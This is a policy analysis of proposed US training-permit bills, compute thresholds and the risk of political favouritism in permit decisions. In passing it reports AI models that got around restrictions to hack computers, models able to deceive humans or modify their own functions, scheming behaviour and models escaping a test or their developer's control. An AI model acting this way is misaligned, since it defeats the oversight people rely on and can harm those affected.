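# Government approval of AI training compute and its protection from political pressure

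## What an approval gate for AI training is and how politics can bend it

An approval gate is a legal requirement to get government permission before doing something. Drug makers need permission to sell a medicine, and power companies need it to build a nuclear reactor. Several American proposals would require approval for the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce or substantially improve an AI model, or for large purchases of the chips they run on. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires permission to train a model. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a bill to require it was gaining support before a Democratic majority takes over Congress. A company may have billions of dollars of chips waiting on such a permit, so whoever can grant or refuse it can use that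 power to reward the company, punish it or extract concessions from it.

### Training compute and why regulators look at it

An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights little by little until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

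*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for its predecessor GPT-2. Training runs of this size need thousands of AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors built for the purpose, linked into a cluster that works as one system. Once a model is trained, answering a user's question takes little compute, although answering hundreds of millions of users can take more in total than the training did. A gate on training does not cover this later use.

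A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists can measure little except compute. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Chips are also physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for regulating compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They add that large clusters are hard to hide, operations are easy to count, and a handful of firms control key steps in making the chips. A developer can estimate the compute of a run in advance, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards.

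Cost further reduces the number of developers to regulate. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and in September 2024 Belfield thought regulators could focus only on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He acknowledges that the case for regulating through compute would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them with far less compute or on scattered machines.

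Compute is only a stand-in for danger. A small model trained on biological data may be riskier than a much larger chatbot, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The law-journal article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to trigger closer scrutiny, and basing that scrutiny on other evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a quantity, such as training compute, is compared with a fixed value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and whoever exceeds that value gets more regulatory attention.

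### Registration, notification and approval

The requirements above the threshold can vary widely. Under a registration duty, a developer or chip owner puts its name and equipment on an official list. A notification duty goes further by requiring the developer to tell the government about a particular run, though the developer need not wait for an answer. Under approval before training, the developer may not start the run until the government consents. Approval before release allows the run but bars the developer from publishing the model's weights or selling access to the model until the government agrees.

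The important difference in this series is between notification and approval. Training can proceed if officials ignore a notification, but not if they ignore an application for approval, unless the law provides otherwise. Notification can still give officials sensitive information that they could misuse, but they need a further legal power to stop training.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call both kinds of consent "approval regulation" and draw on aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. Nuclear power shows most clearly how the two can fit together, because the builder of an American reactor needs permission to construct it and a licence to operate it. Belfield sketches a gradual path in which companies would first give notice of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually may need a regulator's consent, as they already do for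 rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He adds a separate decision before release, based on independent tests.

Training permits and release permits expose a regulator to different pressures. Before training there is no model to test, so the official must judge a forecast of its abilities and the company's plans for security and evaluation. With so little evidence, an official who decides for a bad reason can easily present a refusal as caution or an approval as confidence. Before release the official has test results, which should constrain the decision somewhat. But by then the company has already paid for training, so an official who wants a concession can ask for more. A release permit also does not protect against theft of the model from the company's servers or harm from the company's internal use of it.

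Current American policy leans towards overseeing models at release rather than during training, and the executive branch leans away from permits altogether. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would let the government block models but not training runs. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an attempt to speed up AI innovation and improve security together. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order also explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

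### Executive Order 14110, a duty to report

The United States has previously used a compute threshold to decide which AI models companies had to report, but it did not require approval for training. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to disclose current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

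Owners of clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, but real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

Section 4.2 did not let the Secretary refuse a training run. It required notification, and something close to registration for the clusters. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies concerned on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a standing system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. They could continue training in the meantime.

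The order had a narrow legal basis in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President, among other things, collect information from industry for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds the main public arguments against this use of the Act legally dubious, but calls the open-ended reporting unusual because earlier surveys under the same power had been snapshots of an industry. No court had settled the matter when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled with one signature.

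According to the Institute for Law & AI, a president might in theory use another part of the Act to build a partial approval gate, by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements written by Commerce. The institute thinks this unlikely and notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. It also argues that, in the vast majority of cases, the executive should not create a comprehensive licensing programme for a transformative technology without Congress. A practical reason to agree is that if one office can create the gate, set its terms and abolish it, companies have a strong reason to seek that office's favour.

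### Six ways to bend a gate

Politics has a proper place in any permit system. Congress decides whether the gate exists and which risks count, and voters who want fewer large training runs can elect people to tighten the law for everyone. Here, political pressure means influence on a permit decision for reasons that the governing law does not make relevant. Under a safety statute, for example, a company's campaign donations are irrelevant, whether they would help or hurt its application.

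Case-by-case discretion leaves more room for such influence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, says that discretionary enforcement can target one company, whereas it is hard to exert arbitrary power over one company by writing rules that are the same for every device. It also describes licences that expire, which an authority can revoke by declining to renew them. Requiring a permit for each training run would involve a lot of discretion, and every new run would create another opportunity for pressure.

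The simplest abuse is to approve an ally's application. For example, the regulator's director might clear a training run because the company's chairman raised money for the president, even though staff judged the safety plan incomplete. The agency could also reject a lab's application because its chief executive endorsed the losing candidate, even though it had approved a matching application a month earlier.

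Officials can also grant the permit in exchange for a political favour. For example, a company might receive its approval a week after agreeing to build its next data centre in a powerful senator's home state. Such exchanges are hard to identify because regulators routinely attach conditions to permits, and many of those conditions are sensible. This one is objectionable because the data centre's location has nothing to do with the safety of the model.

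Officials can quietly hurt a developer by delaying, without ever deciding on its application. If a developer has criticised the administration, for example, officials might send it a fourth round of questions the day before their decision is due, leaving its cluster idle for another three months. Frontier training runs take months and tie up a large share of a company's computing power, so the wait alone may lose the developer its lead over a rival. Officials can just as quietly help a favoured firm by not enforcing the rules. Inspectors might discover that the firm had trained above the threshold without a permit, and be told by their superiors to close the file.

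In these five cases the pressure comes from people in government, but it can also come from the regulated firms. Regulatory capture is a regulator's habit of serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. An agency that hires most of its reviewers from the two largest developers might, on their advice, adopt a testing standard that only those two can afford to meet. Companies' influence may begin before any agency exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft of an AI bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* This shows why people worry about capture, though it is not evidence of it, because the draft would bind Anthropic too and lawmakers need technical advice from somewhere.

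Political interference is harder to detect when there are few applicants. If Belfield's five to ten companies each did one or two frontier runs a year, the regulator would receive five to twenty applications annually (more if the threshold were lower). When an agency issues fifty thousand licences, researchers can use its records to find out whether one group of applicants waits longer than another, but they would have almost nothing to compare in twenty decisions about very different models.

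Wrongful refusals are also more likely to be challenged than wrongful approvals. A company that is refused a permit has the lawyers and the motive to contest the decision. Nobody may contest a wrongful approval, because the company won't object and the people its model endangers may never learn that the application was weak.

### The price of insulation

Insulation means rules and institutions that make such influence harder, riskier or easier to detect. Examples include a fixed term of office and removal protection, a law that lets an official be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The obvious democratic objection is that voters cannot easily correct an official whom no elected politician can move. A protected director might block every large training run for years out of excessive caution, or approve runs that most of the public thinks reckless. Voters could elect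 a new president and still have the same policy until the director's term ends.

One reply is that elected politicians should decide in the statute how much risk the country will accept, and the protected official should only apply that rule to each application. This seems right to the extent that the statute is specific. If it only requires a model to be "acceptably safe", the official has to make a good part of the political decision, because nobody can say what is acceptable without weighing the model's dangers against its benefits. The vaguer the statute, the more of that decision the official makes, and the stronger the case for letting voters influence the official through someone they elect.

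Protection from politicians may also do little to limit the industry's influence. A director who need not fear the White House can still depend on developers for information, staff and a later career. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute and recommend substantive and procedural safeguards on every control. Some procedural safeguards, such as requiring officials to publish their reasons and log their contacts with politicians and companies, give voters more information without reducing their control, although developers will object that some of the material is commercially or militarily sensitive.

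A protective feature should be judged by whether it makes political pressure less effective in both directions or only reduces wrongful approvals by making wrongful refusals easier. Suppose a second agency must agree before any permit is issued. A president who wants to help a friend now has to pressure two agencies, but one who wants to hurt an opponent still needs only one and can choose the more pliable. Publishing the reasons for each decision, by contrast, makes both unjustified approvals and unjustified refusals harder to defend. A feature that trades one error for the other may still be worth having, particularly if a wrongly approved run could do irreversible damage. The argument for it then depends on which error is worse, and its supporters should not present it as protection from politics.

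## The training permits proposed in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the broadest federal bill to require government approval for advanced AI. It would let one cabinet secretary decide which models count as advanced, which companies may build them and which models they may release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Energy Department a much narrower role, and an earlier bill would have put a review office in the Commerce Department. Every bill in the current Congress, the 119th, lapses in January 2027 unless a member reintroduces it.

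### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and both versions are in committee.

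The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also act against systems with what the sponsors call precursor characteristics, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A third and much larger category, advanced AI, covers systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Work on these advanced systems would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules.

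Press accounts differ on what would need permission after the pause. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval before deployment, whereas Wilkins, writing in November, described permission to train. The fuller accounts include both. Stan reports that the department would have to charter a company before it could develop or sell advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes an authorization to develop or distribute the models and a separate approval before deployment. By these accounts, a company would need a charter to train an advanced model lawfully and further consent to release it.

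It is less clear whether a chartered company would need consent for each training run. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment. If submitting the plan is enough, the company only has to notify the department before training, and an official who wanted to hurt the company would have to wait for the release decision or threaten its charter. If the department must accept the plan, the bill requires a permit for each run as well as a charter. The sponsors could clarify this with one sentence when they reintroduce the bill.

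A charter also exposes a company to political pressure, because losing it would close the company's whole advanced AI business. A hint that the department is reviewing the charter could be enough to make the company cooperate. However, officials would have fewer occasions to ask for favours than if each run needed a permit, because a company applies for a charter once.

### What the secretary could decide alone

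The new secretary would have unusually broad control over who is regulated. According to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, the secretary's office would have exclusive authority to set and update the criteria for advanced AI through a rolling threshold. The secretary would also write the safety rules, grant the charters and approve the releases. The secretary could help one developer without intervening in its application, by choosing criteria that cover a rival's next model but not the developer's own.

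Little in the sponsors' outline would stop this. The department would have an advisory board of experts. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the board as a source of independent scientific and technical advice, but gives it no vote on a charter and mentions no body that could reverse the secretary's decisions. In practice the president could, because the president can fire cabinet secretaries. Companies could presumably also sue, but a judge would have little to measure a decision against if the statute leaves the criteria to the secretary.

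The sponsors had narrowed the definition of superintelligence by the time they released the text. The September 3 summary included any system that could match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A hostile official could have argued that this covered chatbots already on sale. The September 23 press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains. The first version also counted the ability to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government, while the second mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" is an improvement because politicians often accuse their opponents of undermining the government, and an official could have interpreted the word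 very broadly.

The precursor characteristics are still loosely defined. Researchers can get many current language models to deceive someone in a test, so an official could apply that criterion to almost any developer and overlook it for a favoured one. Accounts also differ on what would follow from such a finding. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with precursor characteristics, while Stan describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign that the department would watch for. A ban would end a company's project, while a warning sign might lead to more tests.

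The pause has different political effects from the charter. It applies to every developer of advanced AI at once, so nobody can use it to single out a critic, although it protects the lead of whichever company has the best finished model when it begins. Its end is easier to manipulate. A Senate majority that wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm a secretary. A president who wanted a short one could quickly fill the department with sympathetic staff and have them issue undemanding rules, which could leave developers with a lenient regulator within months.

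### Penalties under the bill

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside the companies, who violated the law recklessly. Under American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to break the law. The News International reports that individual employees could also be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar call this the corporate death penalty, and compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled, whether or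 not anyone had applied for a permit.

Heavy penalties make sense if the harm could be irreversible and the companies are rich enough to treat a fine as a business expense. They also give developers more reason to stay on good terms with officials. For example, a developer might train a model slightly above the threshold because of an honest dispute over how to count operations. If the worst outcome is a fine, the developer can defend its count in court. But executives who face 20 years in prison may prefer to settle on almost any terms, which might include demands unrelated to safety.

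Landes points out that the ban needs a definition of superintelligence that can survive constitutional scrutiny. This is partly a question of fairness to defendants, since American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid. A clearer definition also makes it harder for an administration to prosecute only the companies it dislikes.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

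Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment to test powerful models. Developers would not need permission to train a model, but they would have to cooperate with the program, including by supplying detailed information about a model's training and architecture. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting these requirements. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

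The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has complied with its duties, not on how the model performed in the tests. A developer could therefore cooperate fully, receive alarming results and still release the model without breaching the ban. Supporters of strict regulation may reasonably think this defeats the purpose. But basing the ban on compliance limits what an official can do to an unpopular company, because a court can check whether a developer handed over its training records much more easily than whether its model is too dangerous.

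The Energy Department could still use its requests for information to treat developers unequally. It might ask a disfavoured developer for ever more detail and treat each unanswered question as non-compliance, while asking its competitor for a short report. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That could ruin a small developer, though one of the largest might pay it to release a model before its rivals.

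Congress would keep more control over the bill's scope than under the Sanders and Casar plan. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to pending bills, puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders and Casar threshold, and reports that the Energy Secretary could change the definition only by a rule that Congress approves. The definition of superintelligence is also stricter. A system must show, or be easily modified to show, all of the listed characteristics, according to the text in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, whereas either of two is enough under the Sanders and Casar definition.

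The tests would cover more than weapons and loss of control. Congress Docket's list of adverse incidents includes threats to critical infrastructure, scheming behaviour by the AI and a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. Civil liberties are a legitimate concern, but the two parties disagree sharply about what threatens them. Successive administrations might disagree about whether a chatbot threatens them by declining to discuss certain views or by repeating those views. A bad finding would not by itself block deployment, so the immediate damage would be to the company's reputation.

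The larger risk lies in the permanent system that the bill would make the government plan. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, praises this requirement. Within 360 days Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, and the options for preventing or managing superintelligence would include nationalization. MIRI also values the information that testing would give officials in the meantime. A company in the programme would know that the department testing its model was helping to decide whether the government should take over the industry. That would give the department considerable influence over the company, even without a formal power to refuse approval.

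### A Commerce office and three kinds of licence

An earlier bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models and the advanced chips that run them. A group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) opens with findings about AI's benefits and its possible misuse by bad actors. Romney and three colleagues had outlined the approach in April 2024, under which developers would notify the government before training and need a licence before release.

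Their outline covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. A short list like this usefully limits officials' discretion. A reviewer who wanted to refuse a licence for political reasons would have to show that the model made one of those threats worse, not just make a general claim that it was bad for society. But such a licence might do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control without helping anyone build a weapon.

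The Commerce Department would be a natural place for such an office because it already controls exports of AI chips, and that experience would help it understand the industry. But the department could then be deciding on a company's export licence while reviewing its model, and a company that needed both approvals would have reason not to argue with officials about either.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, went further in its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024). It proposed that national regulators issue a training licence to developers of frontier models, a compute licence to operators of large computing facilities, and an application licence to those whose new uses would substantially extend a licensed model's abilities. A developer could not escape this system by renting machines, or by training a modest model and expanding its abilities later. But a developer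 that rents its machines would depend on both its own training licence and the data centre operator's compute licence. A regulator could therefore stop a training run by finding fault with the data centre, without giving a reason for refusing the developer.

### Stopping construction instead of training

Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres in S. 4214, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee on March 25. The moratorium would last until Congress enacts a law that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. It would slow the growth of training compute without requiring anyone to examine a training run. It would also affect companies that use data centres for other purposes.

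A blanket moratorium offers few opportunities for favouritism because officials have no applications to approve. Congress would decide when it ended, although someone might have to judge whether a law was protective enough to end it. Companies that already own large data centres would suffer least and might not want the moratorium to end soon.

Some communities already control construction more directly, through local ballot measures. Landes cites a count of about 45 measures on data centres during the 2026 midterms, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The votes were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so they show that a limit on building compute can be popular, but not that voters support training permits.

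### Arguments over the bills

Sanders and Casar argue that voluntary restraint is no longer enough. In their September 23 release, they cited AI models that got around restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated research into smarter AI. They also said that companies that claimed to want a slowdown had continued to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

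These are good reasons for someone outside the company to have a say, but they do not show that it should be a single cabinet secretary. If the danger is as great as the sponsors believe, granting approval to the president's friends would be as alarming as requiring no approval at all, so supporters of a strict bill have more reason than anyone to worry about who will administer it.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others object that a pause in the United States alone would let China catch up. Sanders answers that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear treaty despite being adversaries, and the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban. But the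 domestic pause would start before any such agreement existed, so the objection is a serious one unless one believes that an American lead itself makes the world less safe.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is generally sceptical of new technology regulation, objects to the whole approach. Its *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), which predates all of these bills, advises governments to regulate the outcomes of AI systems instead of the process of building them, and to make rules for particular sectors instead of for the technology in general. Under these principles, nobody would need permission to train a model, and a bank regulator would deal with one that discriminated against borrowers.

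ITIF's approach would spread power among many agencies, none of which could shut down an AI developer, which is an advantage if the worry is political abuse. It also suits harms that appear when a model is in use and that a regulator can correct afterwards. It would do much less about a model that is stolen before release or hacks its way out of a test, because no sector regulator would be responsible for the model at that point. Supporters of a training permit and ITIF disagree mainly about whether such harms are likely and serious enough to justify giving an official this much power.

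### After the November 2026 elections

The Associated Press said the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and reach the floor. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence on "day one". The News International says it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will agree.

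President Trump can still veto bills after the elections. He opposes sweeping federal oversight and ruled out licensing in his June executive order. Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A standalone training permit is therefore very unlikely to become law before January 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. Supporters have a better chance with a narrower measure inside a defence or spending bill that he is reluctant to veto. The Hawley and Blumenthal testing programme, which already has a Republican sponsor, would fit in such a bill more easily than a new cabinet department.

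If the sponsors did override a veto, President Trump would nominate the first Secretary of Artificial Intelligence and would have the power to charter AI companies under a law written by his opponents. The Senate could reject his nominee but not choose its own. Democrats who would object to Trump having this power have a good reason to limit the secretary's discretion now, and so do Republicans who expect a Democratic president in 2029.

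The table compares the four bills by who would decide and how much freedom the law would leave them.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Who would decide | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Building or selling advanced AI without a charter, and deploying it without approval | Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Very wide: the secretary sets the criteria for advanced AI, writes the rules and applies them |
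| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Deploying advanced AI without complying with the testing programme | Secretary of Energy | Moderate: the secretary runs the programme and its demands for information, but Congress must approve a new definition |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616, lapsed) | Frontier models and advanced chips | AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | Moderate to wide: officials review individual models, with a focus on misuse |
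| Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Building new data centres | Congress, by passing a safeguards law | Narrow: there is no individual application to grant or refuse |

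## Thresholds: which training runs need permission

A compute threshold determines which developers have to apply for a permit. In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would cover those trained with more than 10^26, the figure in President Biden's executive order. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but developers who exceed it must assess and reduce risks and do not need permission. On a very large cluster, 10^25 operations take a few days and 10^26 about a month.

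### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives for leading models, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold and well below the higher one. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should be the number in use, or the estimate will be far too high.

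The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. The cluster does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it passes 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and reaches 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, reaching 10^26 would take about 39 days.

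An inspector can check one estimate against the other, because the developer describes the model and the data centre keeps records of the chips. A large discrepancy suggests a mistake or undisclosed work on the chips. The inspector also needs to know which number format the developer used. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the wrong assumption can double or halve the result.

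### Why a number is harder to bend

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill (text on Congress.gov), defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, but several of its other provisions depend on judgement. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI deviates from its designers' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended. An official could apply that to a chatbot that swore at a customer. Two engineers with opposite politics would count about the same number of operations for a model, but they could disagree about whether it was out of control. If a critic of the government trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, an official could claim it exceeded a 10^26 threshold only by getting the arithmetic wrong, and the developer could show a judge the error.

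Before spending money on training, a developer also knows whether the run will cross the threshold and need an official's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that early notice helps companies prepare.

The choice of threshold is still open to political pressure. Companies will lobby over whether it should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and a developer that plans to stay just below it may benefit. But legislators choose the threshold in public, apply it to every company, and usually don't know how large each company's future runs will be. They can also make any one number matter less by setting several thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 proposal under which developers of smaller models would only have to register and run standard tests, while developers of the largest models would need a permit.

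### What counts towards the total

Compute is easiest to calculate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They may also use synthetic data, which another model generated for the purpose.

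Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the higher threshold. If the regulator leaves out either of the last two items, the total falls below the threshold. An official who could decide case by case what to count might include both items for a critic and omit one for an ally, and either decision would look technical.

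The EU has partly dealt with this. Its law counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). S. 2938 has no such list. It defines computing power as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models, which could include the compute spent answering users' questions. A court would probably exclude this, because the threshold applies to systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Until then, an official could claim that a popular model had crossed the threshold after its release. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence to the bill.

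It is also unclear what counts as one run. Developers train in stages, go back to earlier saved versions and build several models from a common base. A statute should say when the stages count together, and who is responsible if a second company continues the training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. Legislators will not foresee every case, but they can require the regulator to publish one counting method in advance and apply it to every developer. This would settle most disputes before they could affect an application. No industry standard for measuring and reporting training compute existed when the law-journal article appeared in 2025.

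Regulators could instead set the threshold lower, to allow for later improvements. The article cites estimates that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. To allow for a 30-fold gain, a regulator worried about models at the 10^26 level would have to set the threshold near 3 × 10^24, and would then have many more models to examine.

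### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each threshold. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate based on chip supply and spending and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They assumed 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecast for the cumulative number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

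| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within the 90% ranges. But they had fitted the model to data from those same years, which weakens this result as support for the forecast. The counts they cite for April 2025, about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, are consistent with the forecast but came too early to test it. A count at the end of 2026 would be a much better test, although many developers do not publish their training compute, so any count has to rely partly on outside estimates.

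If the forecast is roughly right, the choice between the two thresholds will matter less over time. In April 2025 the lower one covered about fifteen times as many models as the higher one, but by the end of 2028 it would cover only about twice as many. The medians also imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028 alone, far more than the handful of applications a regulator might expect at first. More applications would make unequal treatment easier to detect, but they would also lengthen the queues at an understaffed office and give it more say over who waited. An American permit system would not match these figures exactly, since it would include runs that never led to a release and exclude models trained abroad.

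### Who may move the number

A threshold needs updating because algorithms improve and because better safeguards may make models acceptable that were once worrying. Whoever updates the threshold can favour one company over another.

The fastest way to update a threshold is to let one official change it. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce revise its threshold as needed, and under the Sanders and Casar bill the new AI secretary would adjust the figure annually, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Suppose the secretary's ally plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a rival plans one of 1.5 × 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt the ally's run but not the rival's, without naming either company. The secretary could defend the change with a good argument about better algorithms.

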